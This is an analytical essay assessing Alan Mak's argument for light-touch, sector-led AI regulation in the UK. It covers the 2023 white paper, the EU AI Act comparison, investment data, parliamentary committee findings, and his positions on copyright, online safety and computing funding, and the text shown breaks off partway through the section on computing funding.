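# Alan Mak's case for light-touch AI regulation in the UK

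## The 2023 white paper and Alan Mak's role in Conservative technology policy

Alan Mak, the Conservative MP for Havant, spoke for his party on science and technology from November 2024 to July 2025. He argued that the state should regulate artificial intelligence only as a last resort, that Britain gained by staying outside the European Union's AI rules, and that the Labour government was putting this advantage at risk. The approach he defended came from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which set it out in a March 2023 white paper that Michelle Donelan presented to Parliament as technology secretary. Mak held no government post at the time.

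### How the white paper's system works

Britain already had regulators for medicines, finance, communications and personal data when AI products reached those fields. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) left AI to these bodies and created no new AI regulator. The argument for this sector-led approach is that the danger of AI depends on how it is used. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop can do little harm, while similar software used in medical diagnosis can do a great deal. Ministers therefore refused to assign a single risk level to a whole technology or industry. They also wanted regulators to consider what would be lost by not using AI, for example in health care or heavy industry, as well as the risk of using it.

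To keep the regulators roughly consistent, the government gave them five principles to apply:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and the people responsible for them should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
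- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

These principles had no legal force of their own. The UK government feared that rigid new requirements would hold back innovation and leave it slow to respond as the technology changed, and it wanted more evidence before legislating. Industry strongly supported this choice. Some regulators thought it insufficient and told ministers that they lacked the legal basis to take the principles into account. Ministers partly accepted this, and expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period, when Parliament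 had time, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without one. The duty would have applied to regulators, not companies, and a regulator could still have decided that a principle required no action in its field.

"Light-touch regulation" here means this preference for guidance and existing law over new binding rules. Industry, however, had told the UK government that the lack of any cross-sector AI rules created uncertainty, and that conflicting demands from different regulators would hurt small firms most. Some risks might also fall into gaps between regulators' remits.

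The central government functions were meant to address that complaint. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, including unlikely but catastrophic ones, and watch for new developments. They would help regulators interpret the principles in compatible ways, and measure whether the framework was reducing risk and supporting innovation. They would also inform businesses and the public, track how well British practice fitted with foreign rules, and support a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help firms bring new products to market. These functions would support the regulators, who would remain responsible for enforcement.

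### A hiring tool under British and EU rules

The UK government illustrated how the parts work together with a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which uses AI to shortlist candidates from their application forms. The main danger is that the software will mark down candidates from groups that employers have rarely chosen for certain jobs.

Several laws already applied in 2023. The Equality Act 2010, overseen by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, prohibits discrimination in hiring, whether or not software is involved. Data protection law, overseen by the Information Commissioner's Office, requires the firm to handle applicants' personal data fairly and restricts fully automated decisions. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate oversaw the conduct of recruitment agencies. Ministers wanted the three bodies to write joint guidance, which could cover what information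 the firm should provide, how it should vet suppliers and test for bias, and how a rejected candidate might contest the result. The firm could also use published technical standards on transparency and bias. It would not need approval before using the tool.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts such a tool in a category fixed in advance. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It also lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, for which the maker must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the product so that a human can oversee it. Employers who use the tool also have duties. Chatbots and AI-generated media are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and most other uses to few or none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines.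 The duties take effect in stages.

The law firm Freshfields summed up the white paper as rejecting any wide-ranging law like the EU's. Mak relies on this contrast, but it is easy to overstate, because the EU's categories also depend largely on what a system is for, so both approaches regulate uses. They differ over who judges the risk and when. EU legislators judged it in advance, for whole classes of product, in binding law, whereas British ministers left each regulator to judge it as cases arose.

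### The February 2024 response

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper, returns to the example of a hiring tool and exposes a gap in legal responsibility. A fictional accountancy firm buys a shortlisting tool from a British supplier, which built it on an overseas developer's foundation model, a large model that other companies can adapt to many purposes. An applicant, Ms Smith, complains of discrimination, and an investigation traces the problem to biased employment data used to train the model. Yet it is difficult to hold anyone liable under equality law except the accountancy firm, the last company in the chain. The firm may have had no way to find the bias, and the developer, which could have prevented it, has little legal reason to try.

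In its 2023 white paper, the UK government acknowledged that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. It raised the possibility of compulsory reporting for models above a certain size, but judged that specific action would be premature.

By 2024 the UK government was prepared to go further, and set out what it called a pro-innovation case for binding requirements on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models, often known as frontier AI. It suggested identifying these models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of their capabilities. Their developers might have to disclose facts about training data, manage risks, meet standards of corporate governance, or act against misuse and bias. Companies had already agreed to voluntary measures, and the new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security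 Institute) had begun testing advanced models, although it was not a regulator. Ministers doubted that this would always be enough. They wrote that commercial incentives might not match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become harder to govern as more firms built such systems.

The UK's Conservative government wrote that AI's challenges "will ultimately require legislative action in every country", once understanding of the risks had matured. Ministers would consider a law only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and they had found a targeted remedy. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures properly, conclude that existing legal powers were insufficient, and be confident that the new duties would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

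Conservative ministers accepted that binding duties on frontier developers would come, but disputed the timing. They set demanding conditions for legislating, left the government to judge whether those conditions were met, and gave no date. Conservatives could therefore have quoted the document accurately to support either legislating soon or waiting for years. The party lost power in July 2024 before it had to choose between them.

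In its response, the UK government gave existing regulators £10 million to develop expertise and practical tools, part of a package of more than £100 million whose largest item was £80 million for nine research hubs. It issued guidance on applying the five principles and asked a number of regulators to publish plans by 30 April 2024, covering the AI risks in their fields and their own ability to deal with them. It also planned a steering committee to coordinate the work, and kept the legal duty to have regard to the principles under review. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who works on public procurement, saw "very little movement" from the original proposals and a regulatory structure still under construction. His reading is fair for the sector-led system, since a year after the white paper ministers were still asking regulators whether they had the skills to run it, but it fits the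 passages on frontier developers less well.

### Mak's posts and his earlier writing on technology

Mak came to AI through a broader idea, the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Senedd Research's *March of the robots* (2017), a briefing for the Welsh legislature, traces the idea to Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. Schwab saw technologies that join the physical, digital and biological worlds as a fourth wave of change, after steam, electricity and electronics. AI was one of these technologies, along with drones, 3D printing and driverless cars.

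Mak had been an MP for little more than a year when he opened a Commons debate on 8 September 2016, which he co-sponsored with the Labour MP Peter Kyle. In his speech, *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Mak (2016) said that the countries best placed to benefit from that revolution had nimble free markets, low taxes and "a competitive regulatory environment". He recalled the folly of making a man with a red flag walk ahead of early cars. He also asked the government to fund technology in the regions, buy British products and invest in digital networks, so his free-market case still included a substantial role for the state.

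The following month Mak founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and he formally launched it in March 2017 with the Chancellor, Philip Hammond. Such groups are informal gatherings of MPs and peers with no power to make policy. In a joint article for The Times, Mak and Schwab wrote that the new group would connect politicians with innovators and address the legal, ethical and economic questions that new technologies raise.

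Mak's most specific views on regulation concerned the EU's precautionary principle. He had backed Remain in the 2016 referendum, but by November he wanted to use Brexit to drop the principle. In an article for the business newspaper City AM, *Shelve the EU's anti-innovation precautionary principle* (2016), he objected that it made inventors prove their products harmless even without a scientific consensus that harm was likely. He blamed it for BASF and Monsanto's decisions to stop research on genetically modified crops in Europe.

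A year later he had softened the proposal. In *Getting to the Future First*, a pamphlet based on his articles for the website ConservativeHome, Mak (2017) called for a "British Innovation Principle" that would apply alongside the precautionary principle. Every public body would have a statutory duty to assess its decisions' effect on innovation as well as the technology's risks. He wrote that this would show Britain was not abandoning health and safety standards. In January 2020 he added on ConservativeHome that the new principle might one day replace the precautionary principle.

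The white paper's instruction to consider what is lost when AI goes unused follows similar reasoning. However, Mak wanted a legal duty to consider innovation, whereas the government kept its AI principles out of law, at least at first. The similar reasoning does not make Mak a source of the policy, because many Conservatives thought this way. Theresa May's government had called for "a more agile approach to regulation" in *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019). A taskforce led by the former party leader Sir Iain Duncan Smith later proposed replacing the EU's precautionary approach with a "proportionality principle", the Law Gazette reported, and ministers cited this taskforce in the white paper.

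Mak saw benefits in regulation as well as burdens. In an October 2017 article, *The case for embracing technological advances must be made now*, he wrote that AI would be too complex and diverse for one simple set of rules, which is close to the later argument for sector-led regulation. But he also wanted rules for driverless cars that face a choice between two accidents, and an advisory council on AI and robotics. He hoped that Britain would write regulatory frameworks for the world to adopt, as it had adopted Greenwich Mean Time. In the 2020 article he proposed a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, partly because the new technologies cut across the responsibilities of departments and regulators. The white paper's central functions were meant to address this problem. All these pieces predate ChatGPT and mostly concern products such as cars and factory robots, so they are poor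 evidence of what he thought about frontier models.

None of Mak's government jobs put him in charge of AI rules. Parallel Parliament's page *Alan Mak* lists him as a government whip from April 2021, as Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury from July to September 2022, and then as out of office until 26 March 2024. He therefore returned to government a year after the white paper was published and seven weeks after the response to its consultation. His last ministerial job, split between the Department for Business and Trade and the Cabinet Office, covered industry and economic security and ended with the general election. After a few months as a shadow Treasury minister, he became shadow technology secretary on 5 November 2024, opposite Peter Kyle, who had helped him secure the 2016 debate. He stepped down on 22 July 2025 to concentrate on Havant, where his majority had fallen from 21,792 votes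 to 92.

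## Mak's argument that regulation should be a last resort

As shadow technology secretary, Mak made his case on AI rules mainly in three short texts. The first was an article for ConservativeHome in late November 2024, three weeks after his appointment. On 13 January 2025 he responded to Peter Kyle's Commons statement on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a report by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford whose 50 recommendations the Labour government accepted. His article in City AM appeared the next day.

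### The argument in three texts

On ConservativeHome, Mak credited the last government's Smarter Regulation programme with "making regulation a last resort, not a first choice". He wanted "a smart state (not Big Government)" that kept existing rules up to date and avoided adding too many. In the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), he said the Conservatives had kept Britain out of the EU's "anti-growth regulatory regime" and so allowed the technology sector to flourish. In City AM, under the headline *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution*, he urged Keir Starmer to keep the Conservative approach.

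Put in order, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. Britain leads Europe in AI. It has the world's third-largest AI market, and more billion-dollar technology start-ups ("unicorns") than France and Germany combined.
2. Conservative restraint in regulation helped to produce that lead.
3. EU rules have slowed growth and driven mobile businesses away. Avoiding them is "a Brexit benefit", and even President Emmanuel Macron of France has admitted the problem.
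4. Labour is moving towards the EU model.

Mak concludes that new rules should be a last resort. He never laid out the argument this way. His pieces are party-political, and in the two from January he wrote more about taxes, delays and spending, including a cancelled supercomputer, than about regulation.

In City AM he praised the "proportionate regulatory base" that Labour had inherited, but he did not mention the white paper, its five principles or any of the regulators that were supposed to apply them in any of the three texts. He did not explain how the Information Commissioner, for example, should deal with a biased hiring tool. Nor did he say how badly existing law would have to fail to justify new rules, although Conservative ministers had published conditions for legislating less than a year earlier. His argument is therefore almost entirely economic. If it succeeds, it shows that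 AI rules are costly, but not that Britain can manage without them.

### Britain's lead and its causes

Kyle and Mak both claimed that the UK has the third-largest AI market. Parallel Parliament's transcript shows that Kyle said it a few minutes before Mak. Neither man gave a source or defined the market. Having a large market also doesn't mean that the UK leads in building the technology. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models.

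Mak's unicorn figure covers technology companies of every kind, so it is indirect evidence about AI. In a review of 2025, Dealroom, a company that tracks start-up investment, reported that Britain had produced 200 unicorns by the first week of 2026, a number only the United States and China had also reached. Britain therefore had more than France or Germany, but this does not show whether it had more than the two combined. Young (2026), in *Start-ups raise record $17bn but British money misses the party*, reported that Britain also attracted 39 per cent of European venture capital in the first half of 2026, more than France, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland together. Mak's first premise is therefore well supported as a claim about start-ups and their funding.

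It is much harder to show that regulatory restraint produced the lead. According to Dealroom, Britain reached its hundredth unicorn six years before its two-hundredth, so around January 2020, when it was still in the EU. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the white paper followed in 2023. Half of Britain's unicorns therefore arose before British and EU rules on AI could differ. Mak might reply that the Conservatives had governed since 2010 and deserve credit for the earlier companies too. Perhaps they do, but that credit would belong to their general economic policy rather than to Brexit or their handling of AI.

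Mak's own account of the Conservative record makes it harder to tell what caused the investment. On ConservativeHome he also listed reformed tax reliefs, £520 million for life sciences, a semiconductor strategy, faster broadband and "full expensing", which lets companies deduct the whole cost of certain investments from taxable profits at once. Any of these might have encouraged investment. Kyle instead credited talent, universities and scientific discovery, and named Google DeepMind, the chip designer ARM and the driverless-car company Wayve. In Dealroom's *UK H1 2026 Innovation Update* (2026), Emily Turner, who runs HSBC Innovation Banking, similarly pointed to the quality of British founders and the depth of the research base.

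Turner's bank lends to the companies she praised, and Kyle was speaking for a government. Still, their explanation fits the dates better than Mak's, because Britain had strong universities long before anyone wrote AI rules. Dealroom also found that five of Europe's ten best universities for spinouts, companies formed to exploit academic research, are British. Those companies raised $2.5 billion in 2025.

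Mak offered no comparison that separates the effect of regulation from other influences. A researcher might compare AI investment in Britain and France before and after the EU's duties began, using other kinds of start-up as a check on national trends. A founder choosing between London and Paris may weigh the AI Act along with salaries, visas and access to investors, so restraint could have helped at the margin, but nothing Mak cited measures how much. His party leader, Kemi Badenoch, treated regulation as one of several causes. Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*, reported her warning that AI companies would not come to an over-regulated Britain. In the same appearance, she also blamed weak capital markets and industrial energy costs, which she put at four times the American level.

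### Macron's criticism and the EU's retreat

Mak told the Commons that Macron had "rejected" the EU's approach to AI. A day later, he said in City AM that Macron had "admitted" that this approach made the EU uncompetitive. Mak gave no date or quotation for either claim.

Macron's criticisms of the Act itself date mainly from late 2023. In November, during negotiations, he said that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive" and should cover the uses of AI rather than the technology, according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). This resembles the reasoning in the British white paper, but he was asking for better rules. After negotiators reached a deal in December, he warned that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". He also noted that Britain would escape the restrictions, according to Brussels Signal's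 *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). He said Europe would have to re-examine the new rules if it lost leading companies because of them.

Macron was making a conditional prediction of harm before the law existed. Two months later, the member states' representatives, including France's, unanimously approved the text, as the law firm Gide recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mak could fairly have cited Macron as a critic who feared that the Act would help Britain. But Mak's word "rejected" is wrong, and "admitted" presents a warning as a finding. If Mak was thinking of a later remark, he did not identify it. The Act's supporters were also making predictions. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, insisted that it would strengthen innovation and give companies legal certainty, ANSA (2024) reported.

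The timing also weakens Mak's claim that EU rules had "already stunted growth". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 February 2025 as the day the first duties took effect. Duties on general-purpose models followed that August. None of the Act's duties applied to companies when Mak wrote his three texts. Some earlier harm is possible, because businesses prepare for laws in advance and uncertainty about a coming law can put off investors. Mak may also have meant older EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. But Britain kept its own version of that law after Brexit, so it cannot explain why Britain would do better than its neighbours.

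Mak named no business that had left the EU. The best-known threat to leave came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said his company might pull out of Europe over the AI Act. Altman soon backtracked, as The Conference Board's *Regulating AI without hindering open source boom* recounts.

Investors kept funding European AI after the first duties began. HumanX's *Europäische KI-Start-ups sichern sich einen Rekordanteil von 55 % am Risikokapital* (2026), an AI conference company's press release based on Crunchbase data, reported that AI took a record 55 per cent of European venture capital in the first half of 2026 and that funding rose 130 per cent on the year before. "Europe" in such figures normally includes Britain, so the rise does not prove that the EU did well on its own. However, Tech.eu's *AI* (2026) lists France and Germany alongside Britain as the countries that dominated the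 region's AI funding. Europe also had a record fundraising month in July 2026, led by Germany and by defence companies, according to Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026). That month is a poor test of the Act because the Act exempts purely military AI.

Investment might have grown even faster without the Act, and venture capital totals don't include start-ups that founders decided not to launch. But the totals do contradict the stronger claim in Mak's ConservativeHome article that regulation can push an AI sector "to oblivion".

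The EU's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act is better evidence for Mak's argument. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to amend the Act, and EU legislators adopted it in May 2026. It moved the high-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow did not exist. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one in August. They published the first of the standards in October 2026.

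The EU wrote detailed duties before anyone had settled how to comply with them, which is roughly what Mak's phrase "last resort" warns against. Some critics think the later changes to the AI Act were too small. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo holds that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had merely bought itself time.

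The delay also weakens his claim about damage, because the Act's most demanding duties on ordinary products have never applied. It temporarily reduces the Brexit benefit too, because until December 2027 a company selling a hiring tool in Berlin is as free of the high-risk duties as one selling it in London. Philip Haynes points out in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the Omnibus also added restrictions on AI-generated child abuse material and on intimate deepfakes made without consent.

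### The investment figures for 2026

The most striking figures in Mak's favour appeared a year after he left the post. British start-ups raised $17 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and AI companies accounted for a record $12.6 billion of it. Young calls the $17 billion a record, but Dealroom, which compiled the figures with HSBC Innovation Banking, describes it as the strongest first half since 2022.

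AI companies accounted for all of the growth. HSBC Innovation Banking's *UK Innovation Update* (2025) put AI start-ups at $2.4 billion of the roughly $8 billion that British companies had raised by the middle of 2025. Excluding AI, the totals were about $6 billion in 2025 and $4.4 billion in 2026, a fall of around a quarter. Some of that fall may be due to relabelling, since software companies now have every reason to call themselves AI companies. But financial technology, long a British strength, also had a bad half-year. Business Quarter's *UK fintech funding falls to decade low* (2026) reported that investment fell from £5 billion to £1.8 billion, based on figures from the accountancy firm KPMG that include mergers and acquisitions.

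Especially attractive AI rules in Britain could explain a surge confined to AI, but so could the worldwide rush into AI at the time. The worldwide boom does not explain everything, because Britain's share of European venture capital also rose, from 30 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 39 per cent a year later. A few huge deals explain much of the rest. Rounds of $250 million or more brought in $8.6 billion, over half the total, according to HSBC Innovation Banking's *UK Innovation Update H1 2026* (2026). The largest, $2.1 billion, went to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. When so few companies receive so much of the money, one or two investors' decisions can move the national share by several points.

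The size of the increase also depends on the measure used. Dealroom's venture capital figure doubled, but Ingham (2026), in *Digital and tech firms take £11.6bn of £14.4bn UK equity haul*, reported Barclays data showing that British equity investment rose by 26 per cent over the same period.

The figures show that Britain's arrangements were not keeping large investors away. Only 16 per cent of the large rounds involved a British investor, so most of this money came from foreign funds that could have invested elsewhere. That gives Mak's view some support, because Britain still had no dedicated AI law. But the figures also count against his prediction that Labour's taxes and red tape would squander the country's lead, since Labour had by then been in office for two years. They don't show whether people harmed by AI had any protection.

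### The gaps between existing regulators

The most thorough official criticism of the case for relying on existing regulators came in September 2026, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The report drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee's twelve members, MPs and peers from several parties, included three Conservatives. The committee accepted that many laws may already apply to AI but called the overall picture "patchy and confused".

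The committee objects that several regulators each deal with some of the harms, which can leave people unprotected in the gaps between them, and that no single body co-ordinates the regulators. It also objects that powerful developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have less money and less chance of spotting a fault. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), links these problems to the fact that British law mostly takes effect when an organisation puts a system to use, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block it.

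Conservative ministers had anticipated much of this. They planned central functions to co-ordinate the regulators, and in 2024 they described Ms Smith, the fictional job applicant whose only realistic legal claim was against the employer at the end of the supply chain. Two and a half years later, the committee reported that the law did have this weakness.

The committee asked for an AI Bill with duties graded by risk, a new regulator, bans on some uses and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It thought the EU AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for duties on companies in the supply chain, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (2026). But its Labour chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country's approach was fit for purpose. The government's answer was due by 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December,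 according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

Mak had left the front bench by then and his three texts contain no reply, but a defender of his view could reasonably reply that a gap in the law is a reason to fill that gap, not necessarily to pass a general AI statute. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute read the white paper as a choice between existing regulators and a new one. Some existing regulators, such as the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, already work across the whole economy, so "sector-led" regulation has fewer gaps than the name suggests.

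Evidence from Labour's own AI minister also supports Mak's argument. Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee in February 2026, in the session *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that existing law and liability apply to AI as they do to any technology, and that the task was to make regulators more capable. Computer Weekly reported that regulators told the committee that resources were their main hurdle and that they already had teams working across their boundaries. If regulators mainly lack money and expertise, a new statute would not provide either.

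The Commons science committee, under the Conservative Greg Clark, had reached a similar position in 2024. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reported that the committee judged the sectoral approach right but warned that gaps might open. According to Tech Monitor, the committee also wanted ministers and regulators to publish guidance on who is liable under existing law. A defender of Mak's argument could add the EU's missing standards, which suggest that a comprehensive law written early may need rewriting before it starts to work.

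This is a good answer to the complaint about co-ordination, which better funding and a stronger central team could largely meet without legislation. It does less for people in Ms Smith's position. Guidance can explain who is liable under present law, but it cannot make developers liable where the law does not. More funding would not let a regulator stop a release without authority from Parliament. A consistent defender would have to accept some new law on those two points, perhaps a narrow change extending equality law to the companies that build and supply these tools. That would broadly fit the idea of regulation as a "last resort", since existing law and guidance would have been tried first. Mak never said whether he would support such a change.

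## Where Mak asks the state to do more: copyright, online safety and computing power

Mak pressed ministers to act on copyright, children's safety online and computing power. He wanted the state to do more on online safety and computing power than it was doing under Labour. He wanted a quick decision on copyright but would not say what it should be.

### The choice between licensing and an opt-out

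AI developers train their models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them in copyright. Under a licensing rule, a developer needs the owner's permission before using a work, and usually pays for it. Under an opt-out, the developer may train on the work unless the owner has reserved the rights, so a novelist who does nothing lets AI companies train on her books.

In December 2024 Labour opened a consultation with four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, create a broad exception for training, or create an exception with an opt-out and some transparency about the works used. Ministers preferred the opt-out. Most of the 11,520 respondents rejected it, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many had used or adapted template letters, so the count partly reflects how well creators had organised.

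Creators objected that AI companies would use their work without paying and then sell products that compete with it. They also thought an opt-out impractical because, for example, a photographer cannot easily reserve the rights in copies of a picture that other people have posted online. Many AI developers wanted an exception, but some in the sector also disliked Labour's version, because it would have been stricter than other countries' rules and so would not have drawn AI development to Britain. Companies often train models where copyright law is most flexible, so a strict British rule may move training abroad without earning British authors anything. However, the UK government found that the market for licences was growing, although companies publish little about their deals.

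A minister who prefers light-touch regulation could take either side on copyright. An opt-out would let AI developers use work without negotiating unless its owner objects, which weakens the owner's property right. Keeping the present law requires no new legislation but is harder on AI companies. Labour's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that copyright already blocks the training of frontier models in Britain.

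### The debate of 12 February 2025

The Commons debated Labour's Data (Use and Access) Bill two weeks before the copyright consultation closed. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), Mak first supported wider use of data, then called Labour's approach to AI and copyright "a total failure". He complained that ministers had waited six months, launched the consultation just before Christmas and published no impact assessment, although the creative industries were worth £124 billion and employed more than 2.4 million people.

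He also criticised the proposal itself, saying that making journalists, songwriters and film makers opt out was "not the solution" for the creative industries. The proposal could also bring Britain close to the EU's copyright directive, which he said had produced "widespread uncertainty" about what counts as a valid reservation of rights.

The worry about uncertainty is reasonable, because an opt-out only works if developers can recognise it and choose to respect it. A year later the UK government accepted that the available technical tools did not meet every owner's needs. The comparison with Europe, however, reverses Mak's usual complaint that the EU burdens AI companies, because EU law on training data is more permissive than British law. It lets developers use publicly available works without a licence under certain conditions, and Labour's plan would have loosened British law in a similar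 way. Someone mainly concerned about the burden on AI companies might have welcomed Labour's plan.

Mak himself suggested that Labour accept a Conservative proposal from the House of Lords to develop international technical standards for watermarks, which are signals embedded in a file that software can detect. A minister in the Lords had already agreed to take the work forward. Supporting these standards did not commit Mak to either a licensing rule or an opt-out, because the consultation had presented technical standards as a possible part of both.

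Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, said Conservatives had given the impression a few weeks earlier that they favoured the opt-out, and asked whether Mak was now against it. Mak replied that the creative industries considered it unfit for purpose and that his party would hold Labour to account. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said Mak had seemed to oppose the opt-out and had then described the same process as the consultation did, and asked whether he agreed with it. Mak told him to listen to the sector. When Kyle asked again, "Yes or no?", Mak answered that there was no point asking him because he was not in government. Mak promised amendments to make ministers respond to their consultation sooner.

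Later in the debate, the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins complained that Mak had left the creative industry unsure where the Conservatives stood, and asked him to clarify. He said that the government should bring forward its proposal and that the opposition would respond once the consultation closed, which was "the proper order in this House". Collins said her party opposed the opt-out because opting out is harder for creators than opting in, especially for individuals and small businesses.

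Although an opposition may reasonably wait for a final proposal before deciding how to vote, Mak had already condemned the opt-out, and Collins showed that a party could take a position during the consultation. Mak's silence also spared him from choosing between the technology start-ups he championed and the creative industries he praised in the same speech.

The consultation closed on 25 February. On 7 May, as the Bill finished its passage through the Commons, Mak said Labour had "let down our content creators", again without saying what rule he wanted. He came closer to supporting licensing in July, when he asked about talks on a collection of copyright-cleared British media that AI developers anywhere could license for training. The question, listed in Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Mak*, was based on a recommendation in the AI Opportunities Action Plan and did not commit him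 to any policy.

Mak raised the subject again on 4 February 2026, by then as a backbencher. In Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), he asked Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, to accept that unresolved rules on data mining and copyright were driving jobs abroad in both AI and the creative industries. Kendall replied that the government's AI growth zones would create 15,000 jobs and that she was meeting both sides. Mak gave no figures for the jobs lost. He blamed the uncertainty rather than the present law, which let him speak for both industries, although any rule that settled the question would disappoint one of them.

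### UK copyright policy since March 2026

Six weeks later ministers dropped the opt-out as their preferred policy. Kendall (2026) told Parliament on 18 March that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected it and that the government "no longer have a preferred option". In the accompanying report, ministers wrote that they would not reform copyright law until they were confident the changes would serve both the economy and the public. They described their evidence on how copyright affects AI in Britain as "limited and uncertain", so nobody had good grounds for saying how many jobs had been lost because of the dispute.

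Kendall announced further work instead of a bill. Ministers would consult in the summer on digital replicas, which are AI-made copies of a person's voice or face. A taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would produce an interim report in the autumn. Ministers also promised a review of the tools creators can use to control their work online, and a working group for small creative organisations.

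Progress has been slow. In *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan petitioned for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Ministers replied in August that they were still considering what greater transparency could achieve. In October Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, had to ask which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after a departmental reorganisation, and when the consultation on replicas would start (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). At the end of November Judi Dench, Ian McKellen and other actors signed an open letter from the union Equity calling for "personality rights" against unauthorised deepfakes, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026).

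The courts may clarify part of the law before ministers do. The picture agency Getty Images failed to persuade the High Court that the AI company Stability AI was liable for infringing its copyright in the UK, and took the case to the Court of Appeal. In *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the law firm Pinsent Masons expects other issues to remain open whatever the judges decide.

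Mak's complaint about delay has therefore held up well, but it is awkward for him. Ministers have left existing law in place and are collecting evidence before they legislate, much as the Conservatives proposed to do for AI in general in the 2023 white paper. Mak treated this approach to copyright as a threat to jobs.

### Online safety and the case for boldness

Mak was far less hesitant about protecting children. The Online Safety Act 2023, a Conservative law, requires online platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. The communications regulator Ofcom enforces it. On 25 June 2025 Mak told the Commons that the Act gave Labour "all the sweeping powers they need to act". He quoted the technology minister Feryal Clark as saying that implementation must be "as proofed against judicial review as possible". He asked why she cared more about protecting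 the government than protecting children.

Clark replied that the Conservatives had delayed the legislation and watered it down. Mak then cited Ian Russell, who set up the Molly Rose Foundation after his daughter's death and believed Britain was "going backwards" on children's safety. Mak said that Labour was being "timid when they should be bold" and that legal caution was coming before safety. Clark answered that the work was on schedule and that ministers would add measures where the Act had gaps.

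On a narrow reading, none of this conflicts with treating regulation as a last resort, because Parliament had already passed the Act and Mak was asking ministers to use existing powers. But he was also proud that his own party had imposed a broad, binding law on technology companies, and he did not explain why online platforms needed such a law but AI developers did not.

Mak's impatience with legal caution is harder to reconcile with the rest of his case. Four months earlier, he had criticised Labour's copyright consultation for failing to provide legal certainty. Through judicial review, a court can strike down official decisions that exceed the law. If Ofcom moves too quickly and a platform wins in court, children may wait longer for protection and companies will not know which rules apply.

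The best explanation is that he made an exception for children, whose protection he said should be a top priority for every government. He never called it an exception or said how far it extended, and it may have covered some adults too. In the February debate, he listed Conservative amendments on sexually explicit deepfake images among Labour's defeats in the Lords and noted their wide support. Those amendments used new legislation to address a harmful use of AI, and he raised no objection to them.

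### The £1.3 billion for computing power

Mak's most persistent demand was for public money. In August 2024 Labour dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. About £800 million was for an "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, able to perform a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers suited to AI. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer, according to Holyrood's *Scottish supercomputer project hit by £1.3bn UK Government budget cut*.

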